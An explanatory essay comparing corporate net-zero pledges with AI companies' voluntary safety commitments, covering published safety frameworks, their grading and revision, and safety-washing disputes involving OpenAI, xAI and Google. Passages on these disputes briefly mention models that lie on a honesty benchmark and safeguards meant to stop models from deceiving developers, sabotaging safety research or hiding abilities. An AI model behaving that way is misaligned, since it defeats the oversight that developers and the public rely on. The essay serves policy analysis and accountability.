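# Corporate net-zero pledges as a warning about voluntary AI safety commitments

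## Net-zero pledges: what companies promised and what happened

A net-zero pledge is a promise to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and to remove or offset the rest, so that net emissions reach zero by a set year, usually 2050. The idea goes back to the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments called for a balance between the greenhouse gases that enter the atmosphere and those that leave it. Companies, banks and cities soon took up the phrase. By the end of 2022, 3,904 companies had set some target for reducing their emissions, according to *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025). Nearly all such targets are voluntary commitments, public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. AI companies made similarly voluntary safety promises to the US government in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The climate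 promises are older, and some of their deadlines have already passed.

### What a pledge covers

The value of a pledge depends heavily on which emissions it covers. Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what the company itself emits, from its own furnaces, boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 is what power stations and other suppliers emit to produce the electricity, heat or steam that the company buys. Scope 3 is the rest of the value chain, including emissions from other suppliers and from customers using the product. For an oil company, scope 3 is by far the largest, because most of the emissions come from customers burning its fuel. Such a company could therefore meet a net-zero pledge that covers only scopes 1 and 2 while selling more oil than before.

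Offsets also leave room for companies to overstate their progress. A company buys carbon credits, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has avoided or removed, and subtracts them from its own total. This helps the climate only if the project would not have gone ahead without the money from the credits, a condition carbon traders call additionality. If a landowner sells credits for sparing a forest that nobody planned to fell, the buyer reports lower net emissions even though the sale has kept no carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere.

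Targets also differ in their unit of measurement. An absolute target limits total tonnes of emissions, while an intensity target limits tonnes per unit of output or revenue. If a firm goes from emitting 100 tonnes to make 100 units to emitting 150 tonnes to make 300, its intensity halves even though its total emissions rise by 50%.

All of these choices leave room for greenwashing, which means giving a misleadingly good impression of an organisation's environmental conduct and is different from missing a target. A steelmaker has failed honestly if it publishes a serious plan, spends money on it, falls short because the cheap hydrogen it counted on never arrived, and reports the shortfall. Another company may meet every target it set and still greenwash, if the targets left out most of its emissions and its advertising did not mention that. The UN High-Level Expert Group's *Integrity Matters*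 (2022) lists several reasons why organisations had not acted on their pledges. Some may have underestimated the task or understood "net zero" differently, some may never have intended to deliver and wanted only the good press, and many others were trying in good faith but lacked money or know-how. Outsiders can find it hard to tell honest failure from greenwashing because they cannot observe a company's intentions, but they can check what a target covered and whether the company reported the result.

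### The UN expert group and its demands

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the expert group on 31 March 2022, according to the United Nations. Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, chaired the group, whose 17 members included a former governor of China's central bank, a board member of the insurer Allianz and an environmental campaigner. The group was created because net-zero pledges had multiplied since the Paris Agreement, and so had the criteria for judging them, some strict and some loose. In the group's terms of reference, the UN warned that loose criteria allowed greenwashing and also hurt serious companies, because doubts about weak pledges spread to all of them.

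The UN expert group reported in November 2022, at the COP27 climate conference in Egypt. Many of its demands would close one of the loopholes described above. Most executives who promise net zero by 2050 will have retired long before then, so the group asked for targets every five years, starting with 2025, consistent with halving global emissions by 2030. The targets had to include absolute cuts and cover scopes 1, 2 and 3. A business without scope 3 data had to explain what estimates it was using or how it would get the data.

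The group said companies could buy high-quality carbon credits on top of their own reductions, and encouraged those on track to do so, but no credit could count towards an interim target. It also said no organisation could claim to be net zero while it built or invested in new fossil fuel supply, which meant banks had to immediately stop lending to any company planning new coal mines or coal plants. The group wanted companies' lobbying to match their pledges. A company should disclose its trade association memberships, press those associations to support climate policy, and be ready to leave if they would not.

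Finally, companies had to publish comparable progress reports every year and have independent third parties verify the reported emissions cuts. The alliances they joined were to have a transparent process for removing members that did not meet their commitments. The group observed that few alliances had such a process at the time and that there was no international system for verifying pledges.

These recommendations were not binding, and the group's last one was that governments turn them into law, starting with large corporate emitters. It gave two main reasons. The first was that "verification and enforcement in the voluntary space is challenging". The second was that a firm that keeps an expensive promise may lose market share to rivals that made none. Two-thirds of the largest listed businesses had no net-zero pledge, and neither did most privately held and state-owned companies. A rule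 that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. Although the group wrote that "voluntary commitments can only take us so far", it credited voluntary action with working out good practice and building support for regulation.

### What became of the targets for 2020

Pledges for 2050 cannot yet be judged, so evidence on completed promises has to come from older, more modest ones. Jiang and colleagues studied corporate emissions targets that ended in 2020, using data from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), which collects companies' answers to a yearly climate questionnaire. They kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions, which left 1,041 firms that together accounted for about 5% of annual global emissions. They excluded scope 3 emissions as too hard to measure and compare, and the average target was a cut of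 about 24%, so these targets were much easier to meet than net zero.

The researchers counted a target as achieved if the firm reported reaching it, and as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in the 2021 questionnaire but had fallen short. They classed a target as disappeared if the firm had stopped mentioning it before then without having reached it. The sample excluded firms that had stopped answering CDP altogether, so every disappeared target belongs to a company that kept filling in the questionnaire.

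| Outcome of 2020 target | Firms | Share | Firms issuing a press release on the outcome | Firms with media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 1,041 firms, 88 (8.5%) are known to have missed their targets, but the true rate depends on the 320 that did not report an outcome. Some of those had absolute targets and had disclosed enough emissions data for researchers to calculate the result, and 63.2% of this group would have missed. If the same share held for all 320, about 202 more firms would have missed, bringing the total to 290 and the miss rate to about 28%.

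This extrapolation could be wrong in either direction, because firms with intensity targets may have done better or worse than firms with absolute ones. The failure rate would be 8.5% if every disappeared firm met its target and 39% if none did. Even at 28%, most firms met their targets. Not every disappearance is suspicious. Jiang and colleagues found that some firms had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and that the disappeared firms as a group did not cut emissions significantly less than the achievers. But the disappeared firms had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains little of the pattern, since only 15% of these firms disappeared in 2020. In the energy sector, only two firms failed, while about 39% disappeared.

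The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of these reports acknowledged the miss. The media covered just three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx put the miss in the headline. Over the following days, the two companies' shares did worse than expected by about 5.8% and 4.2%, respectively, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that only firms that admit a miss are punished for it, which gives firms an incentive to keep quiet.

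Jiang and colleagues compared firms that missed their targets with firms that met them on share prices, shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage and rating agencies' environmental scores. They found no significant penalty for the firms that missed as a whole. The one exception they report is a lower score from the rating agency MSCI for firms that had missed an unambitious target. Announcing a target had no significant effect on share prices, but long-term media sentiment improved, and so did the environmental scores from both of the agencies they studied. A company could therefore get most of the reputational benefit by announcing a target and had little to fear from missing it.

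These results rest on self-reported data, although firms labeled as missing their targets did cut emissions by less than those labeled as meeting them, as one would expect if the labels are right. Firms with 2020 targets were also larger and had better environmental performance than other firms reporting to CDP. Firms that set targets later tended to perform worse environmentally, so the record for 2030 could be worse than the record for 2020.

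Achievement rates were lower in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price, mostly because more targets disappeared there. This finding complicates the UN expert group's case for regulation. Firms under more pressure may prefer to drop a target quietly rather than miss it in public, or claims of success may be less reliable where no rules apply. The data do not show which explanation is right. Jiang and colleagues still favour rules that make firms disclose their targets and report progress yearly, which would make it much harder to drop a target quietly.

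### Whether pledges changed anything

Meeting a target does not by itself show that the pledge worked, because emissions might have fallen anyway. The company may have closed an old coal boiler that was already due for closure, or the local power grid may have become cleaner. As with carbon credits, the pledge has to be tested for additionality, meaning whether it changed what the company would otherwise have done. Counting met and missed targets cannot answer this, because every company in the count had a target. Answering it requires a comparison with similar organisations that made no pledge.

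*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) made that comparison for European banks. A bank contributes to emissions mainly through the companies it finances, since its own offices emit little. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group, had promised to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050. Each member had 18 months from joining to set interim targets for the sectors it considered most important, such as power generation or oil and gas. The paper used data on the banks' worldwide lending and the European Central Bank's register of loans to companies, which covers nearly all bank lending to firms in the euro area.

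The raw numbers flatter the banks. In the version of the paper that the European Central Bank published, Sastry and colleagues report that alliance members cut lending to the sectors they had targeted by about 20%. A bank could put that in its annual report and be telling the truth. But other banks were changing their lending as well, so the authors calculated

effect = (T₁ − O₁) − (T₀ − O₀),

where T is the change in lending to targeted sectors and O the change in lending to other sectors, with the subscript 1 for alliance members and 0 for banks outside the alliance. If the pledge had pushed members out of polluting industries, the result should be clearly negative. It was close to zero. With 95% confidence the authors could rule out that membership had reduced lending to firms in targeted sectors by more than 2.6%.

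Sastry and colleagues found no sign that alliance members were helping polluting customers change, which is the reason banks often give for keeping them. The strategy is reasonable in principle, since steel and transport have few substitutes and need capital to become cleaner. But firms that borrowed from members were no more likely than others to set climate targets, and their verified emissions under the EU's carbon trading system did not fall significantly. Members also had not expanded their financing of renewable power projects faster than other banks. Membership did raise a bank's MSCI rating for environmental, social and governance conduct by 0.6 points out of 10, which fits the pattern of the 2020 targets, where companies were rewarded for making announcements.

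The alliance dated only from 2021, and a loan made in 2022 to rebuild a steelworks may not lower emissions for years. The comparison would also miss any influence the alliance had on banks outside it. Morse and Sastry (2025), in *The Economics of Net Zero Banking*, note that banks without commitments were pursuing low-emission investments too. Other researchers have found that climate-committed banks did pull back from coal or from high-emitting borrowers, but mostly in data on syndicated loans (large loans that several banks make together). These make up only around 15% of the lending that Sastry and colleagues examined, so their broader data seem the better guide for banks. Results may be better outside finance. Sastry and colleagues cite work by Bolton and Kacperczyk which found that firms with climate commitments lowered their emissions.

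### The alliances come apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance no longer exists. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025), and it already represented over 40% of the world's banking assets when it had 138. *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (Jessop, 2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a joint promise by competing banks to steer money away from fossil fuels could look like a boycott. The European evidence, at least, showed no significant boycott.

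Banks began leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. ESG Dive (2025) reported that six of the largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, left between late December and early January, and that Canada's six largest followed before the end of January. In April the alliance tried to keep its remaining members by dropping the requirement that they aim strictly at limiting warming to 1.5°C, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. Barclays explained that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that its remaining members had voted to close it, though its guidance on setting targets would stay available to any bank that wanted to use it.

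Politics may not be the whole explanation. Currency News' *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025) included an argument that the banks "didn't need much of a push", because fossil fuels remained profitable and the alliances had never made much business sense. The two accounts are compatible, because a promise that costs little to make and brings in little money is easy to give up once it attracts lawsuits.

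Banks can also leave an alliance and keep their targets. Early in 2025 Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal and its interim 2030 goals, but the other five large US banks kept theirs, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Singapore Law Watch's *regulators industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) reported that Singapore's banks carried on with their net-zero plans after the closure. Those banks did lose a common standard and a body to report to.

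Fund managers went through a similar episode, but their group reopened with a weaker commitment. The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative had more than 325 members at its peak in 2024, according to ESG Post's *NZAM relaunches with 250+ asset managers after revising climate commitment*. It suspended its work in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. By then, Republican-led states were suing several large managers over alleged "climate cartels". In October 2025 the initiative stopped asking members to commit to aligning their portfolios with net zero by 2050, as Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported. It reopened in February 2026 with over 250 signatories, fewer of them American, and a commitment statement that, ESG Dive noted, no longer referred to reaching net zero in 2050. Members now support the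 global goal "in their individual contexts", as the initiative puts it, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a member had broken such a promise.

Banks continued to retreat from their net-zero commitments through 2026. In October, Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) reported that leading banks were weakening these commitments and in some cases withdrawing them. The same day, the TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026), a review of 36 large banks, judged that the sector was still at an early stage in supporting a low-carbon economy. The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance, a group of pension funds, insurers and other investors managing their own money, has remained active, however. It had 87 members with $9.2 trillion at the time of the COP30 climate conference in late 2025. UNEP FI's *Latest News and Press Releases*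 reported that in June 2026 the alliance backed investors' call for a robust EU carbon trading system.

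## What AI companies promised in 2023 and 2024, and how much they delivered

AI companies made their voluntary safety commitments in two batches, to the White House from July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both deal mainly with frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. A company can publish everything it promised in terms too vague to be useful, or write a good policy and then ignore it, so publication alone doesn't show that a policy is good or that the company follows it. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a policy far more easily than whether it follows that policy.

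### The eight White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises, grouped under safety, security and trust.

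On safety, companies promised to "red-team" new models by having internal and external testers try to make the models do something harmful. The tests had to give significant attention to weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. Companies also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other.

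The two security promises were to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

The other four promises were meant to earn public trust. Companies would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and what they should not be used for. They would also prioritize research on societal risks and help apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

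These promises covered only some future models. The July 2023 text applied to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as part of that frontier. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. In September the White House changed the clause to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That extended the promises to new models from companies behind the frontier, but still left out models already on the market.

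The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The text also did not define what would count as keeping a promise. The promise to advance privacy, for example, has no number or deadline, unlike a corporate emissions target for 2020. The companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The US government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that it did not undo the commitments.

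### What companies could show for them

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the official text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it. Google had published enough to earn the point for limiting access but not the other two, so it scored 33% on that commitment.

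| White House commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

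OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Different versions of the paper give the overall average as 52% or 54%. The full paper's table of scores shows that the companies earned 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%, and the results section of the conference version gives the same figure.

The paper also gives two different results for model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, while the table gives 23%, with ten at zero. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in the abstract's count and full marks in the table. On either count, most signatories had published nothing that earned a point for protecting weights.

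The 92% score for marking AI-generated content overstates what the companies did, because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. Without that commitment, the average drops to about 47% over the remaining 26 indicators.

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company might protect its model weights well but not publish how, because a detailed description could help a thief. That does not fully excuse secrecy, though, because at least one company published enough to earn each of the three points on weights. Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories. Wang and colleagues doubt that it made sense to ask companies that mostly do not develop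 models to protect weights better.

A zero on public reporting is harder to excuse because the companies had promised to publish these reports. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. This does not prove that the other 11 broke their commitments, because the July 2023 text did not cover a flagship model unless it beat the industry frontier.

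Scores could also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scoring also took a good deal of judgement. Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

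The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' ordinary business was already closer to what the commitments asked for. If so, the commitments had little additionality for those companies, but the study could not test this because it scored only signatories. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment.

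### The Seoul commitments

The companies at Seoul made a promise that was easier to check, to produce a document by a set date. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) appeared on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories. Nine of them had also signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. In February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined, bringing the total to 20.

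*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced in AGORA) repeats the White House promises almost item by item as current best practice and then goes further. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. The text includes a pause commitment, under which a company would, in the extreme, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company would publish a safety framework setting all of this out by the Paris summit.

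The pause commitment is less strict than it looks, because each company chooses the thresholds that trigger it, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain what they changed and why. They may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from disclosing it would be out of proportion to the benefit. The UN expert group wanted independent verification of net-zero pledges, but the AI companies agreed only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders are involved in assessing their models and checking whether they follow their frameworks.

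### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which AI risks it tests for, what level of risk it considers unacceptable, and what it will do if a risk reaches that level. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Most later frameworks share its basic logic, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces to the "if-then commitment", under which a company must have safeguard Y in place if its model has capability X.

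OpenAI's framework, for instance, has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI says it will not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. The "Critical" level includes a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At this level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

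METR, a research organisation that helped develop the idea of such frameworks, compares the published ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2024). The December 2025 version lists nine common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployed models, conditions for halting deployment or development, a schedule for tests, and internal or external oversight. Another is a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, because an inadequate test can make a dangerous model look safe. The risks the frameworks most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

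Several frameworks lack elements that the Seoul text explicitly required. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no condition for halting development. Anthropic had one but dropped it in February 2026. Cohere's framework concentrates on serious harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but these are mostly not the catastrophic risks that other companies' frameworks address.

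### Who published one

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has none from 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, as Zhang and colleagues note, but the other five companies counted as not having one are from France, the United States, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

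The deadline seems to have had an effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three safety policies. By May 2025, three months after the Paris summit, twelve companies had published one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Some of those companies might have written one anyway, especially with European rules on the way, but the timing is better evidence that a pledge changed behavior than anything researchers found for the banks' net-zero alliance. The count then stopped rising, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve developers with a framework in September 2026. Signatories that missed the deadline faced no formal penalty, and more than a year later they still had not published a framework.

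### Whether the frameworks are any good

The most detailed grading comes from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, measures them against a stated limit and reduces them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions.

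Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best scores any company had achieved on each criterion, which gave a total of 54%. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying what its competitors already do, but would still reach only about half of what SaferAI considers good practice.

Stelling and colleagues caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries they borrowed from have had decades to develop their methods. This explains the low scores for analysing and evaluating risk better than it explains those for governance. Even the composite reaches only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon. On governance, the composite reaches 75% while the median is 20%.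 Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a senior risk officer or give internal auditors a role, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The frameworks are also worded so loosely that, as with the asset managers' revised commitment, it is hard to catch a company violating them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable test. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development. Several judge their risks relative to what competitors have released, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own frameworks.

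SaferAI's percentages depend on its criteria, which follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the graders. The graders mainly checked whether a commitment appeared in the company's document. They did not test whether the company kept it, so a careful firm with a thin document would score worse than a careless firm with a thorough one.

### Whether companies follow them

The public evidence is thinnest on this question. Homewood and colleagues observe that it "often remains unclear" whether companies adhere to their frameworks, because the people who carry out the work know far more about it than anyone else, including the company's own board and most of its staff. Published test results show that a company ran some tests, but outsiders usually cannot see whether it ran all the tests it promised, or who overruled whom when the results were awkward.

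Homewood and colleagues propose that AI companies hire independent reviewers to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. They distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether following the framework would keep the risks low enough. A company could follow its framework fully and still leave the risks too high. When they wrote in 2025, only Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Such reviews cost money and could leak sensitive information, and a careless one could falsely reassure people, but banks and nuclear operators undergo outside reviews despite similar difficulties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

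Compliance is also hard to judge when the promises keep changing. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Of the changes, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each change. In 30% of cases the account did not mention the change at all. The share rises to 64% when it includes cases where the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, without making clear what had happened to it. By that stricter standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

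This resembles the disappeared emissions targets, although old versions of the frameworks usually survive and a patient reader can compare them. Some caution about the figures is warranted because Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every change for each revision of its policy since version 2.2, while xAI has revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any of the changes.

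## Safety-washing: what it means and the disputed cases

Safety-washing means making an AI company's conduct or models seem safer than they are. Writers on AI safety forums took up the word, modeled on "greenwashing", around the start of 2023, some months before the first White House commitments. They had in mind, for example, a company that shows off its safety team to journalists but gives it little power, or one that says "safety" when it only means that its chatbot avoids offensive remarks. They worried that this would give the public a false sense of security, and that companies would skip the costly work if they could get the credit without it.

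One early reader objected that the comparison with greenwashing fails because outsiders can measure a company's emissions, but nobody agrees on what makes an AI company safe. A researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy may work on making models less biased or more reliable and sincerely call that safety work. Someone who thinks extinction is the main danger might call the same work a distraction, and "safety-washing" could become an insult for anyone with different priorities. The reply was that people also overstate how well they know the right approach to climate change.

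The objection is strong against accusations that rest on the accuser's own theory of safety. It is much weaker when a company has written its own rule, because critics can then compare the company's conduct with that rule. However, this approach favours companies that promise very little, since critics have few commitments to check.

### When a more capable model passes for a safer one

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a narrower sense, to mean presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. Suppose a company trains a larger model that scores higher on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property. The company could advertise the score as progress on safety even if the whole gain came from the model's size.

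To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single score for general capability. They took its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and calculated

cᵢ = w₁bᵢ₁ + w₂bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂bᵢ₁₂,

where bᵢⱼ is the result of model i on test j, rescaled so that every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The weights w come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of tests on which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models in the study, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in results.

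The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and around zero if they are unrelated. A negative figure means more capable models tend to score worse on the safety benchmark.

Two benchmarks that developers used to measure "alignment" with human preferences correlated highly with general capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. Scores on both benchmarks also rose with the computing power used in training, so a developer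 could climb these rankings by spending more on a bigger model.

A high correlation does not prove that anyone misled the public, or even that safety work made no difference. Developers who can afford large models can usually afford more safety training too, which would produce the same pattern. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, because they describe models such as Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which newer models have surpassed. The method is less dated, and the researchers recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

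A company can safety-wash in this narrower sense without breaking a promise. The best-known disputes of 2025 and 2026 did involve promises, and they were about whether a company had deceived people, broken its word, interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour or openly changed the rule. Only deception is safety-washing in itself, but a company that breaks or reinterprets a rule can also safety-wash by still taking credit for the original rule.

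### OpenAI and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, its first model at that level. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53, California's AI safety law.

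OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

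The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

This looks like a contestable reading of a rule, and the critics have the stronger argument about timing. OpenAI wrote the rule, found it ambiguous when a model was ready to ship, and chose the reading that allowed it to ship. It did not hide this, since it published its interpretation. The arrangement of the safety report comes closest to safety-washing. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI writes in the introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards",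 but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. Someone who read only the introduction would have got too favourable an impression.

### xAI's limit on lying

The xAI case leaves less room for interpretation because it involves a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

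This account relies on an article by Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project and is therefore one of the accusers. She argues that lying matters more in models that act on their own, as coding models do, because the danger of losing control of them is greater. xAI's distinction has some basis, since a test built around conversation may be a poor measure of a tool that edits software. But Gallagher mentions no exemption for coding models in the framework, and if there was none, xAI broke its own rule within a week of publishing it.

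The short interval also makes the case fit the definition of safety-washing fairly well. A model a week from release is normally close to finished, so xAI probably knew, or could easily have found out, that it was about to exceed the limit it was advertising. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

### Google's seven days

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

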